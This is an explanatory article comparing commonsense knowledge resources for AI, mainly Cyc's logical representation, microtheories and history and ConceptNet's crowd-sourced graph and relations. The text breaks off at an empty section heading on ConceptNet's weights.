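# Commonsense knowledge resources for AI: taxonomic and encyclopedic bases compared with if-then knowledge about events

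## What counts as commonsense knowledge, and what kinds are there?

Commonsense knowledge is general knowledge about everyday life that people expect one another to have without being told, such as that rain makes things wet, that a mother is older than her child, and that people who have just lost a job are probably unhappy. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried since the late 1950s to give computers this knowledge. One approach is to write it down as a knowledge base, a collection of statements that a program can look up or reason from. Three knowledge bases come up often in the literature. Cyc is a set of logical statements that Doug Lenat's team began writing by hand in 1984. ConceptNet is a network of words and phrases built largely from public contributions. ATOMIC, from the paper of the same name by Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), contains what paid crowd workers wrote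 about some 24,000 everyday events. Cyc's open release and most of ConceptNet mainly record what things are and how words and concepts relate, while ATOMIC records what people intend, need, feel and do before and after an event.

No definition of commonsense knowledge draws a precise boundary. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, defines it as roughly what "a typical seven year old" knows about the world, specifying a present-day, urban, middle-class child in a rich country. Davis excludes book learning, specialised knowledge and conventions, but includes general facts about them. For example, the definition includes the fact that people play cards for fun, but not that a king outranks a jack.

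The human sciences define common sense differently, as a system of beliefs that members of a community mutually uphold. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) builds a test on that idea, scoring a person or a program partly by agreement with the majority of other people. Under this definition, a false belief can be common sense if enough people share it, and what counts as common sense varies between communities. The two definitions probably give the same results for knowledge about cups and doors, but are more likely to differ on manners and money.

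### Why machines lacked it

People rarely state commonsense knowledge. Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021), in *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, attribute this to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, under which speakers leave out what their listeners can supply. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, quote Lenat's remark that saying such things to another person, such as his example that you have to be awake to eat, "would likely be confusing or insulting".

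A program that collects knowledge from text finds too little about what is obvious and too much about what is unusual. News stories mention plane crashes far more often than safe landings. This mismatch between how often people mention things and how often those things occur is called reporting bias. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a robot waiter that should not serve a drink in a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, and ask how often any text mentions that. Asking experts to write the knowledge down raises a related problem, because people hold much of it without ever having put it into words. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* reports that large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, have since made significant progress.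 The knowledge bases, however, date from a time when machines had almost no commonsense knowledge.

The Advice Taker was the first program designed to have common sense. John McCarthy presented it as a proposal, not a running system, at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and the paper, *Programs with Common Sense*, appeared the following year (McCarthy, 1959). In his design, a user gives the program statements in a formal language, and the program draws immediate conclusions from them and carries out any that are commands. In a progress report, McCarthy and Minsky described the point of the design as instructing a computer in declarative sentences as well as imperative ones. A person could then improve the program's behaviour by telling it more about the world, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. McCarthy therefore considered a program to have common sense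 if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of immediate consequences from its inputs and its stored statements.

Thirty years later, McCarthy (1989), in *What is Common Sense?*, recalled that the work was well regarded but that few people emulated it for a long time, "because it proved very difficult". One possible reason can be found in McCarthy's (1984) list of what common sense knowledge includes. The list covers general facts about how events occur in time, the ability of actions to achieve goals, events that happen at the same time, knowledge and belief, physical objects, and naive physics. Half of these items concern events and actions, and none concerns how things are sorted into kinds, which is the knowledge that many later resources mostly collected.

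### Taxonomic, encyclopedic and inferential knowledge

Taxonomic knowledge is knowledge of which kinds of thing fall under which others, such as that a robin is a bird. Davis and Marcus reduce it to three relations. An individual can be an instance of a category (Lassie is a dog), one category can be a subset of another (dogs are mammals), and two categories can be disjoint (nothing is both a dog and a cat). Programs handle this knowledge well because they can infer many facts from a few. Once someone marks mammals as furry, a program can conclude that dogs are furry and that Lassie is too. Categories are less clear outside the animal kingdom. For example, Galileo was a physicist, a native of Pisa and a person charged with heresy, and it is unclear which of these are categories and which are just properties.

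Encyclopedic knowledge consists of the facts a reference work records about particular things, places and people, such as the height of Mount Fuji (3,776 metres) or the capital of the United States (Washington, D.C.). Most of it is not common sense under Davis's definition, but collections and tests of commonsense knowledge contain plenty of it. Do and colleagues had three postgraduate researchers sort 100 questions from each of two popular question sets, CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0. By majority vote, they classed about 27 percent of the first set and 56 percent of the second as knowledge from reference works, textbooks, laws or definitions, with margins of error of 9 and 10 points. One of these questions asked whether electrons are smaller than mesons. The two features that best distinguished common sense from other knowledge were whether people pick it up from their own experience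 and whether it rests only on mutual belief. The samples are small, and the annotators agreed only moderately on some of the labels despite having trained on the same guidelines.

Inferential knowledge is if-then knowledge that links an event to its likely causes, preconditions, effects and reactions. If one person compliments another, the other will probably return the compliment. If someone calls the police, that person probably wants to report a crime. Sap and colleagues contrast knowledge of "what" with knowledge of "how" and "why". Most earlier work had focused on knowledge of "what", which includes taxonomic and encyclopedic facts, and with ATOMIC they tried to supply knowledge of "how" and "why".

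The contrast is useful but rough. ATOMIC also records how observers would describe the person in an event (someone who calls the police seems "responsible"), which is "what" knowledge. The sentence "coffee keeps people awake" fits both kinds. It describes a property of a thing, as "lemons are sour" does, but it also names a cause and an effect, because if someone drinks coffee, that person will probably stay awake. A contributor writing about coffee would file it under properties or abilities, while one writing about the event of drinking coffee would file it under effects. Any count of the inferential knowledge in a resource therefore depends partly on how contributors phrased what they knew.

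Much everyday knowledge also doesn't fit well under any of the three headings. Ilievski and colleagues surveyed 20 sources of commonsense knowledge and sorted the relations in them by hand into 13 finer kinds. The examples below, all about food or eating, follow theirs.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Lexical | "Foodie" derives from "food" |
| Similarity | "Dish" is a synonym of "food" |
| Distinctness | Food is distinct from drink |
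| Taxonomic | Comfort food is a kind of food |
| Part-whole | Dairy food contains vitamins |
| Spatial | Food is in the pantry |
| Creation | A cook creates food |
| Utility | Food serves for nourishment |
| Desire or goal | People eat to stop feeling hungry |
| Quality | Food is tasty |
| Comparative | Home cooking is healthier than fast food |
| Temporal | Eating can cause indigestion |
| Other relations | Food has something to do with refrigerators |

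Most inferential knowledge falls into the rows for desires and for time, which includes cause and effect. Location, use and parts fall somewhere between definition and inference. The categories still overlap in the finer scheme, as Ilievski and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, ConceptNet's relation for location contains some statements that describe parts and wholes. Davis, in a 2024 survey that Do and colleagues quote, calls it "wasted effort" to make the boundaries between common sense and related kinds of knowledge precise. That seems right for deciding whether a single statement belongs, but rough categories are still good enough for comparing whole resources, because they show where one has a lot of knowledge and another has almost none.

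### Four ways to write down a fact

A glass breaks if someone drops it. The simplest way to store this fact is as a triple, a single statement of the form (head, relation, tail), which some papers call a tuple.

(drop a glass, Causes, glass breaks)

A knowledge graph is a knowledge base whose statements are labelled links between nodes, so triples that share a node are connected. If (glass breaks, Causes, sharp pieces on the floor) is added, a program can follow the links from the dropped glass to the sharp pieces. This depends on wording, because a node labelled "break a glass" would be separate from "glass breaks", and the path would stop there unless someone had linked the two.

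A logical rule with variables makes the same fact general in an exact way:

$$\forall x, p, t:\ \text{Glass}(x) \wedge \text{Drops}(p, x, t) \Rightarrow \text{Broken}(x, t+1)$$

The formula means that for every object x, person p and moment t, if x is a glass and p drops x at t, then x is broken at the next moment. The rule applies to any glass and any person, and a program can combine it with other rules to prove things. But it is false, because a glass that lands on a carpet may not break. Ordinary logic offers no way to weaken the rule afterwards. Davis explains that such logics are monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when new ones are added. Telling the program that a particular dropped glass survived therefore produces a contradiction instead of correcting the conclusion that it broke.

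A default rule holds unless something specific overrides it, which allows for exceptions such as a dropped glass that lands on carpet and doesn't break. In default logic, as Davis summarises it, a rule has the form "if α is known and nothing proves β false, infer γ". For the glass, α is that someone dropped it, and β and γ are both that it broke. The program concludes that the glass broke, but withdraws that conclusion if it learns otherwise. In taxonomies, the same kind of rule lets robins inherit the ability to fly from birds, with an exception for penguins.

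The more precise of these forms are harder to write. Anyone can write a triple in a few seconds, but the triple about the glass does not record whether dropped glasses break always, usually or now and then. A triple can also relate only two things. Davis and Marcus point out that one link can state that a restaurant serves to satisfy hunger and another that it serves to make money, but the format cannot express that the hunger is the customers' and the money goes to the owner. A logical rule can express all of this, but writing one takes a trained person's time. ATOMIC's entries fall in between. They are triples, but "PersonX" works as a variable for any person, and the inferences are meant as likely, not certain, much like defaults. However, they have no stated way for one entry to override another.

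### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is how much of the relevant knowledge a resource contains. Accuracy is the share of its statements that human judges accept as true or likely. A resource can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that getting by in a kitchen takes exactly 1,000 facts, and that two knowledge bases try to record them. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Careful base | Sprawling base |
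|---|---|---|
| Statements stored | 50 | 2,000 |
| Statements that judges accept | 49 | 800 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 40% |
| Kitchen facts present, out of 1,000 | 49 | 800 |
| Coverage | 4.9% | 80% |

The careful base is almost always correct but seldom useful. The sprawling base contains most of what a cook would need, along with 1,200 false or silly statements. Which base is better depends on whether a later step can filter out the bad entries.

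Accuracy is fairly easy to estimate by asking people to judge a sample of statements. Coverage is much harder because nobody has a full list of commonsense facts, so researchers use indirect measures. Ilievski and colleagues count the statements of each kind in each source, which shows which kinds a source covers most and least but not how much is missing. Another method is to take a fixed set of events and look up how many of them a resource contains, though a match can fail because two people worded the same event differently. Rare cases make coverage even harder to estimate. Davis and Marcus conjecture that commonsense reasoning has a "long tail", with a few facts that come up constantly and a vast number that hardly ever do. If so, a resource can look nearly complete on a test of common situations and still lack entries for rare ones, such as finding a cockroach in a glass.

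Sap and colleagues explicitly aimed for scale, coverage and quality in ATOMIC. They paid people to write the entries because they expected reporting bias to reduce both the coverage and the quality of anything extracted from text.

### One event and six questions

One of the sample events in ATOMIC is "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee". A reader who knows nothing else about these two people can still answer at least six questions about it:

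1. What is coffee?
2. Where would someone find it?
3. What does PersonX have to do first?
4. Why did PersonX do it?
5. How does PersonY feel afterwards?
6. What could prevent PersonX from making it?

The preparation, the motive and PersonY's feelings all depend on PersonX making coffee, while what coffee is and where to find it do not. Obstacles are an unusual case, since an account of how coffee-making normally goes need not mention them.

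## How does Cyc represent and reason about everyday knowledge?

Cyc stores everyday knowledge as logical statements that hold by default. Lenat began the project in July 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American research consortium, and his company Cycorp took it over in 1995. He wanted to fix the brittleness of expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules and can fail absurdly outside their subject. He liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of the background knowledge such programs lacked: nobody can remember an event that has not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

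### CycL, the language of the statements

In its first years, Cyc used a format much like today's knowledge graphs. Lenat's team found it awkward for stating facts that relate three things, such as that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, or for stating that one government believes something about what another wants. By the late 1980s, the team moved to CycL, a language based on first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") with extensions that allow statements about other statements.

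*An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006) describes Cyc's building blocks. An individual is a single thing, such as Martin Luther. A collection is a kind of thing, such as Dog or SocialGathering. A function makes a new term out of existing ones, so nobody has to invent a separate name for, say, the collection of all ambassadors to Turkey. A predicate turns terms into a statement that can be true or false. For example, biologicalMother links an animal to the female that gave birth to it.

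Two predicates hold the taxonomy together. "Isa" places a thing in a collection, and "genls" places one collection inside a more general one:

```
(isa Lassie Dog)
(genls Dog Mammal)
```

A quantified rule, like the earlier one about dropped glasses, connects the two. In ordinary logical notation it reads:

$$\forall S, T, x:\ \text{genls}(S, T) \wedge \text{isa}(x, S) \Rightarrow \text{isa}(x, T)$$

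Because S and T stand for any collections at all, this single rule works for the entire taxonomy.

CycL also specifies what types of arguments each predicate can take. The second argument of biologicalMother must be a female animal, so the software rejects the claim that a prime number is someone's mother. Matuszek and colleagues argue that these restrictions contain much common sense, and that writing them once for each predicate is more efficient than writing a separate rule against every kind of nonsense.

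CycL treats each event as an individual, to which contributors can attach as many statements as they like. A predicate for "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee" with one slot for each person and one for the drink would have no room for the time, the place or the reason. Matuszek and colleagues illustrate CycL's approach with Martin Luther's burning of a papal document in Wittenberg on 10 December 1520. They enter the event as a social gathering with a date, a place, Luther as an attendee and at least forty university students. The fire is a separate event within the gathering, and it destroys one copy of the document. Without the distinction between a copy and the work itself, the program could infer that the work no longer existed.

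### Microtheories and default truth

Cyc handles conflicts between everyday statements by placing them in microtheories, which are contexts within which a set of statements holds and must be consistent. People can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts, for example, though this is false in total darkness and during heart surgery. Two microtheories may contradict each other. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a Star Wars microtheory that contains several Jedi and a real-world one that contains none.

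Microtheories also save repetition, since statements in the microtheory for 2023 can leave out the year. Each microtheory inherits from more general ones. For example, the one for Canadian professional hockey inherits from those for hockey, Canadian sports and the real world. Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories in 2023. But microtheories make the contributor's job harder. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran reported in 2010 that even a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new statement.

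Within a microtheory, most statements are default rules. Lenat's team at first gave each statement a numerical certainty, such as 0.99982, but nobody knew the real probabilities. Contributors adjusted the last decimal places to make one rule rank just above another, which became unmanageable with dozens of people and hundreds of thousands of rules. The team then dropped most of the numbers, made statements true by default, and added, where necessary, that one was less likely than another.

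Cyc answers a question by collecting arguments for and against each possible answer and comparing them. Suppose that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, that most residents of the city of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, and that Fred is a Spaniard living in Vitoria. Both defaults apply to Fred, and they conflict. Cyc has a further rule for preferring the more specific argument, so it answers that Fred speaks mainly Basque.

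### How the team found what to enter

The Cyc team originally planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but soon realised that the articles left out most of the knowledge a program lacked. Lenat later described the work as "automating the white space in documents".

To find this unstated knowledge, Cycorp's ontologists (the people who write its entries) read random pieces of text and looked for places where a reader has to fill something in. One example in Lenat and Marcus is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers take "its" to mean the horse's, but if "roof" replaces "head", they take it to mean the barn's. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be relying on the knowledge that horses have heads, barns have roofs and barns do not have heads.

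The ontologist then generalises each item as far as possible while keeping it true by default. For example, "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads". Related facts include that anything with a head has only one, that two horses do not share a head, and that a horse keeps the same head all its life. Default rules allow exceptions such as two-headed calves and the mythical dog Cerberus.

Generalising a statement too far makes it false. "Different horses don't share a leg" can safely become "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but not "different objects share nothing", since two objects can have the same owner or price. A software tool helps ontologists generalise by moving up the taxonomy one step at a time, from "horse" towards "physical object" and from "leg" towards "physical part". Another tool warns them when a new statement appears to contradict an old one,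 which often means that the two belong in different microtheories.

General rules can save an enormous amount of writing. Suppose a program needs to infer that a moose is not a mouse. With one statement for every pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing, the base would need about 10,000 × 10,000 statements, or a hundred million. (Counting each pair only once would halve that.) The Cyc team instead loaded the standard biological classification and added one rule:

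$$\forall A, B:\ \text{Taxon}(A) \wedge \text{Taxon}(B) \wedge \neg\text{genls}(A, B) \wedge \neg\text{genls}(B, A) \Rightarrow \text{disjointWith}(A, B)$$

A taxon is any group in the classification, such as a species or a family. The program assumes that two taxa have no members in common unless one lies inside the other. This works because the classification is a tree, whose branches never rejoin. The tree must also be complete. If someone forgot to record that beagles are dogs, the program would assume that no beagle is a dog.

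Lenat considered the number of statements in Cyc a "red herring" because his team, which was trying to finish quickly, preferred one general rule to a million specific ones. The number of statements is therefore a poor measure of Cyc's coverage, and using it to compare Cyc with a resource that lists each fact separately will make Cyc look smaller than it is.

### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus use a small domestic scene to show how the logic works. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The first task is to express the scene in logic, with p for the parent, d for the daughter and e for the event. Slightly shortened, it reads:

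$$\begin{aligned}\exists p, d, e:\ & \text{Person}(p) \wedge \text{daughter}(p, d) \wedge \text{sees}(p, e) \\ & \wedge\ \text{action}(e, \text{Walking}) \wedge \text{performer}(e, d) \\ & \wedge\ \neg\exists f\,[\text{action}(f, \text{Walking}) \wedge \text{performer}(f, d) \wedge \text{startsBefore}(f, e)]\end{aligned}$$

The last line is what makes this a first step, because it rules out any earlier event in which the daughter walked. The program also needs six general premises:

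- A1: People love their children.
- A2: People become happy on learning that someone they love has achieved something significant.
- A3: People smile when something makes them happy.
- A4: A person's first step is a significant achievement.
- A5: Anyone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
- A6: A daughter is one of her parent's children.

The program assumes the opposite of what it wants to show, namely that the parent is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction. Lenat and Marcus spell out the beginning and the end of the argument. One way to fill in the middle is as follows:

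1. A6 and A1 together imply that people love their daughters.
2. Applied to the scene, this means that p loves d.
3. The scene contains no earlier walk by d, so by A4 this walk is a significant achievement.
4. Since p sees the event, A5 implies that p knows d is walking.
5. So p has learned that someone p loves has achieved something significant, and A2 implies that p is happy.
6. By A3, p is smiling.
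7. This contradicts the assumption that p is not smiling, so the program rejects the assumption.

The list of steps also explains the answer, because a user who asks why the parent is smiling can read the whole chain.

Step 5 has a small gap. Under A5 the parent knows the daughter is walking, but nothing implies that the parent knows she has never walked before. A parent who wrongly believed she had walked at nursery the day before might react differently. A human reader fills in the missing premise without noticing, which suggests how hard it is to write down everything that even a simple scene requires.

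The conclusion is also only likely, since most of the premises have exceptions. A6 is true by definition, but if each of the other five independently held 95 percent of the time (an invented figure), all five would hold together only about 77 percent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a long chain of steps that are each usually true can lead to an error.

Only A6 resembles taxonomic knowledge. A1 to A5 are if-then rules about what people feel, know and do, and A2 and A3 describe reactions to events, which ATOMIC's contributors also wrote about. Lenat and Marcus did not have to invent this kind of rule for their examples, since Matuszek and colleagues print one from the knowledge base itself. It states that an event is more likely if some situation gives a person a motive to take part in it. Full Cyc is therefore more than a taxonomy, although a few examples cannot show how much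 of it consists of rules like these.

### One language and 1,100 reasoners

A language that can express almost anything is very slow to reason with. Most builders of knowledge bases solve this by choosing a simpler language, such as triples. Lenat's team kept the expressive language and also stored the same knowledge in other forms, each suited to a particular kind of question. People read and write statements at what Cycorp calls the epistemological level. The faster copies and the specialised programs that use them make up the heuristic level. Cyc had 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

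One of them handles chains of location. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general program would have to link the city to its state, the state to its country and so on up to the galaxy. The specialised reasoner works out every such chain in advance and looks up the answer. Narrower reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. When Cyc receives a question, the fastest reasoner that can make any progress goes first. The others then work on what remains, and the process repeats until they find an answer or run out of time. If an application is too slow, Cycorp's staff show the chain of reasoning to an expert, ask how the expert avoids so many steps, and often turn the reply into a new reasoner.

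Cyc originally used a general theorem prover, which could in principle attempt any question, as its last resort. Lenat noticed that queries reaching the prover had been timing out for decades, more than a million in a row. His team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and he reported that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

In principle, some conclusions may follow logically from Cyc's statements even though none of its specialised reasoners can reach them. Lenat had accepted this limitation by 1995. The first-step example uses proof by contradiction, the standard method of a general theorem prover. It shows what Cyc's statements imply, but the program probably would not find the answer that way today.

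### Size, cost and public versions

The figures for Cyc's size come almost entirely from the people who built it.

| Year | Terms | Assertions | Person-years of work to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 100,000 | about 1 million | about 100 |
| 2006 | more than 250,000 | more than 2.2 million | about 900 |
| 2017 | about 1.5 million | about 24.5 million | not given |
| 2023 | not given | tens of millions | about 2,000 |

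Cyc's knowledge base grew about elevenfold between 2006 and 2017, while the total effort only roughly doubled between 2006 and 2023. Liu (2025) puts the total cost at about $200 million in *Cyc*, an essay based on a large collection of Cycorp's papers, talks and press coverage. Liu calculates that an assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015, and suggests that the later assertions may have been easier to write because they came from commercial projects, where the client's rules already existed on paper.

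According to figures Liu collected, the Cyc team once estimated that writing and testing a single rule took about 80 minutes. At that rate, two thousand person-years (roughly 3.6 million working hours) would produce about 2.7 million rules, even if nobody did anything else. Yet Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc's tens of millions of assertions as written by hand and almost all general rules of thumb. Unless the work became much faster, most of these assertions must be simpler than the rules in the first-step example.

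Outsiders never had access to the whole of Cyc. They could use two smaller versions:

- OpenCyc was free for anyone to download. Its first release, in 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), had about 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts. By 2006 it had 47,000 terms and 306,000 assertions. The last version, OpenCyc 4.0 of June 2012, contained about 239,000 concepts and slightly more than two million facts.
- ResearchCyc was free for research use. Cycorp released a test version in early 2005 and version 1.0 in July 2006. It contained much more of the knowledge base, including facts about particular things, as well as a large dictionary and tools for parsing English. According to Liu, it closed in 2019.

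Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in early 2017 because, according to its notice, users had come to think this fragment was the whole of Cyc. Matuszek and colleagues, who worked at Cycorp, call OpenCyc a "taxonomic projection" of the full knowledge base, meaning that it contains mainly the categories and definitions. They also see some merit in the criticism that it lacks rules explaining what its terms mean. OpenCyc therefore mostly omits the kind of knowledge found in the first-step premises, and a study that measures OpenCyc, as the later comparison of resources does, can't show what full Cyc contains.

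### Did Cyc fail?

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI" in *The Master Algorithm* (2015). He objected that Cyc needed an endless supply of hand-written knowledge and could not develop on its own. Liu reached the same conclusion ten years later with much more evidence, most of it from Lenat's own forecasts.

Lenat intended the hand-written knowledge to be only a beginning. Once Cyc had enough of it, the program was supposed to learn the rest by reading. In 1995 he expected a million statements to be enough to start this process, and Liu reports that in 2001 Lenat predicted 100 million assertions by 2007. Cyc did not meet these expectations. It had about a quarter of the predicted assertions in 2017, and in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described people checking each new statement by hand. They also conceded that Cyc was often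 too slow, that its knowledge was often too narrow or shallow, and that its understanding of English was often too poor.

Lenat defended Cyc by arguing that nothing else was as reliable. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of every statement in it, and the 2023 paper contrasts this with chatbots that invent references. It proposes combining the two approaches. The paper's examples of chatbot errors date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about later models. Others shared Lenat's starting point, if not his method. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed wholeheartedly that useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world.

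Customers did pay for Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lucid, a company set up to sell the technology, was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and Cyc was supposed to find them and explain each choice. In a related project, Cyc looked for biological explanations of statistical links between mutations and diseases. One explanation linked a mutation to early-onset osteoporosis in about ten steps. It also predicted that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check against medical records. Other applications included a terrorism database, which ran from 2004 to 2008, and a program that taught arithmetic to eleven- and twelve-year-olds by having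 them correct a simulated classmate.

These projects show that Cyc could be useful, but not that its common sense made it useful. Liu argues that all of Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods that ordinary software companies also offer. The best evidence that common sense did help is Lenat's 2019 statement that the Cleveland project needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer its queries were already in the knowledge base. If so, the general knowledge did carry over to a specialised field. However, the figure comes from Cycorp, and it doesn't show whether a program built only for heart surgery would have done worse.

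There is very little independent evidence to settle the matter. Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Some organisations had tested it but kept the results private. Davis and Marcus could not tell how much of Cyc dealt with common sense rather than subjects like medical records and terrorism. Liu found no results for Cyc on any public benchmark, even though Lenat often said that one kind of test, working out what a pronoun refers to, requires common sense. The quality of Cyc's everyday knowledge therefore remains largely unknown, although the failure of the plan for it to teach itself is well documented.

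Lenat died in 2023. Cycorp's undated website presents the company as a supplier of "Machine Reasoning AI" to businesses, with hospital operations and supply chains as its main examples. The site lists more than 25 million axioms in the knowledge base, only slightly above the 2017 figure. Other researchers are still looking for a shared resource of this kind. *A Community Driven Vision for a New Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, proposes an open framework that many groups could contribute to using common conventions.

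## How does ConceptNet organise general knowledge?

ConceptNet is a knowledge graph whose nodes are ordinary words and phrases. It was first built to make sentences from Open Mind Common Sense usable by programs, and later versions added several dictionaries and databases. Push Singh, Catherine Havasi and others started Open Mind Common Sense at the MIT Media Lab in 1999. The project asked volunteers from the general public to write the sentences, whereas Cyc employed trained ontologists to write its entries.

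### From volunteers' sentences to a graph

One early aim was a better search engine. Someone who types "my cat is sick" probably needs a vet, but the query doesn't mention one. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) describes a small program that turned this query into a search for "call a veterinarian". It applied eight hand-written rules to English sentences such as "People care about their pets" and "A veterinarian helps sick animals".

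Singh considered using CycL for the project, but volunteers would have had to learn a formal language and its huge vocabulary. The website, which opened in 2000, asked for plain English instead. Some of its roughly 25 activities asked volunteers to fill in blanks, such as "A hammer is for ____" and "The effect of eating a sandwich is ____". Others were more open. After reading "Bob had a cold. Bob went to the doctor", volunteers wrote that Bob wanted to feel better and that the doctor might have worn a white coat. Singh kept the open activities because blanks alone might have collected only the kinds of knowledge the researchers already considered important.

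By 2002, about 8,000 people had contributed 400,000 pieces of knowledge. Singh sorted them by sentence pattern. Scripts and plans made up 14.4 percent, causes and functions 11.9 percent, locations 10.2 percent, and goals, likes and dislikes 5.5 percent. About a third fitted none of the patterns. The volunteers could clearly write about events when asked to.

Hugo Liu then turned the sentences into a graph. Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, describe three automatic stages, which they applied to some 700,000 sentences from 14,000 contributors:

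1. Extraction. About fifty patterns match common sentence forms and turn them into triples. For example, "A lime is a sour fruit" becomes (lime, IsA, fruit) and (lime, PropertyOf, sour).
2. Normalisation. The software corrects spelling, removes words such as "the", and reduces the rest to a basic form, so that "apples" becomes "apple".
3. Relaxation. The software merges and counts duplicates, then adds links that nobody entered. If apples, bananas and peaches are all fruits and all sweet, it adds that fruit is sweet.

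Limes are sour, which makes them an exception to the generalisation about fruit. Cyc has a rule to prefer the more specific of two conflicting defaults, but ConceptNet stores both statements and leaves the choice to whoever uses them.

ConceptNet had 1.6 million triples, about 1.25 million of which were generic links, such as one between "bad breath" and "mint". The other 400,000 or so named a specific relation. The largest groups covered what things are for (115,000) and what they can do (104,000). The order and parts of events accounted for 38,000, motives and desires for 34,000, and causes and effects for 17,000. These last three groups together made up less than a quarter of the specific triples.

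### What version 5.5 combines

Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, describe a much larger graph, which they built from these sources:

- Open Mind Common Sense and its sister projects in other languages
- Wiktionary, a dictionary that volunteers write in many languages
- WordNet, a database that Princeton University began in 1985 and that arranges the senses of English words in a hierarchy, along with similar databases for other languages
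- games that collect everyday facts from their players, such as Verbosity
- JMDict, a Japanese dictionary with translations into several languages
- OpenCyc, from which ConceptNet takes only the hierarchy of categories
- part of DBpedia, a collection of facts from the summary boxes in Wikipedia articles

Version 5.5 has over 21 million edges (its name for links) and over 8 million nodes, of which about 1.5 million are English. Wiktionary supplies 18.1 million of the edges, or roughly 86 percent. By count, ConceptNet is therefore mainly a multilingual dictionary, and a typical edge connects "cold" to its Czech translation, "studený". But Speer and colleagues write that much of its character comes from the volunteers' sentences and the games, which supply statements such as "a car is used for driving". Common words tend to have these specific relations, while rarer words usually have only vague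 ones such as RelatedTo. The total number of edges is therefore a poor measure of how much everyday knowledge the graph contains.

Dictionary material can also cause problems when it loses its context. A dictionary entry can define a slur and warn that it is offensive, but ConceptNet reduced such entries to a link between the slur and an ordinary word, without the warning. People who looked up the ordinary word could then find a list of insults. Speer (2021), in *ConceptNet blog*, reports that version 5.8 used Wiktionary's warning labels to remove many of these links.

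### The 36 relations

Speer and colleagues count 36 core relations but list only 35. The missing one is probably HasSubevent, which appears with a definition on ConceptNet's documentation page, *Relations*. The table below sorts all 36 into four rough groups.

| Group | Relations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Synonym, Antonym, SimilarTo, RelatedTo, FormOf, DerivedFrom, EtymologicallyRelatedTo, DefinedAs, SymbolOf, HasContext, SenseOf, ExternalURL | (slept, FormOf, sleep) |
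| Taxonomic | IsA, InstanceOf, MannerOf, DistinctFrom | (car, IsA, vehicle) |
| Physical, including uses and abilities | PartOf, HasA, MadeOf, AtLocation, LocatedNear, HasProperty, UsedFor, CapableOf, ReceivesAction, CreatedBy | (knife, CapableOf, cut) |
| Events and motives | HasPrerequisite, Causes, HasSubevent, HasFirstSubevent, HasLastSubevent, Entails, MotivatedByGoal, ObstructedBy, CausesDesire, Desires | (exercise, Causes, sweat) |

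Four of the event relations do most of the work of describing how an event unfolds:

- HasPrerequisite links an event to something that has to happen for it to take place, as in (dream, HasPrerequisite, sleep).
- Causes links an event to its typical result, as in (exercise, Causes, sweat).
- HasSubevent links an event to something that happens during it, as in (eating, HasSubevent, chewing).
- MotivatedByGoal links an action to the result people want from it, as in (compete, MotivatedByGoal, win).

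These relations can express answers to five of the six earlier questions about PersonX making PersonY's coffee. IsA can record what coffee is, AtLocation where to find it, HasPrerequisite what PersonX does first, and MotivatedByGoal why PersonX makes it. ObstructedBy can record what might prevent PersonX from making it, just as (sleep, ObstructedBy, noise) records that noise can prevent sleep.

PersonY's feelings are harder to record in ConceptNet. Its Causes relation could link "make coffee for someone" to "gratitude", but the triple would not specify who is grateful. The volunteers' phrasing is often imprecise too. In the triple (visit other countries, MotivatedByGoal, you love to travel), "you" means people in general, and a love of travel is a reason for the trip rather than its goal.

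ConceptNet's taxonomic relations are looser than Cyc's. Cyc has separate "isa" and "genls" links, but ConceptNet uses IsA for both, as in (Chicago, IsA, city) and (car, IsA, vehicle). Its documentation recommends merging InstanceOf into IsA as well, because everyday language blurs the distinction. This can cause errors when a program chains IsA statements together. From (Lassie, IsA, dog) and (dog, IsA, species), for example, it will conclude that Lassie is a species. Cyc avoids this error because it would represent Dog as an instance of Species, not as a smaller collection inside it.

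### What the weights measure

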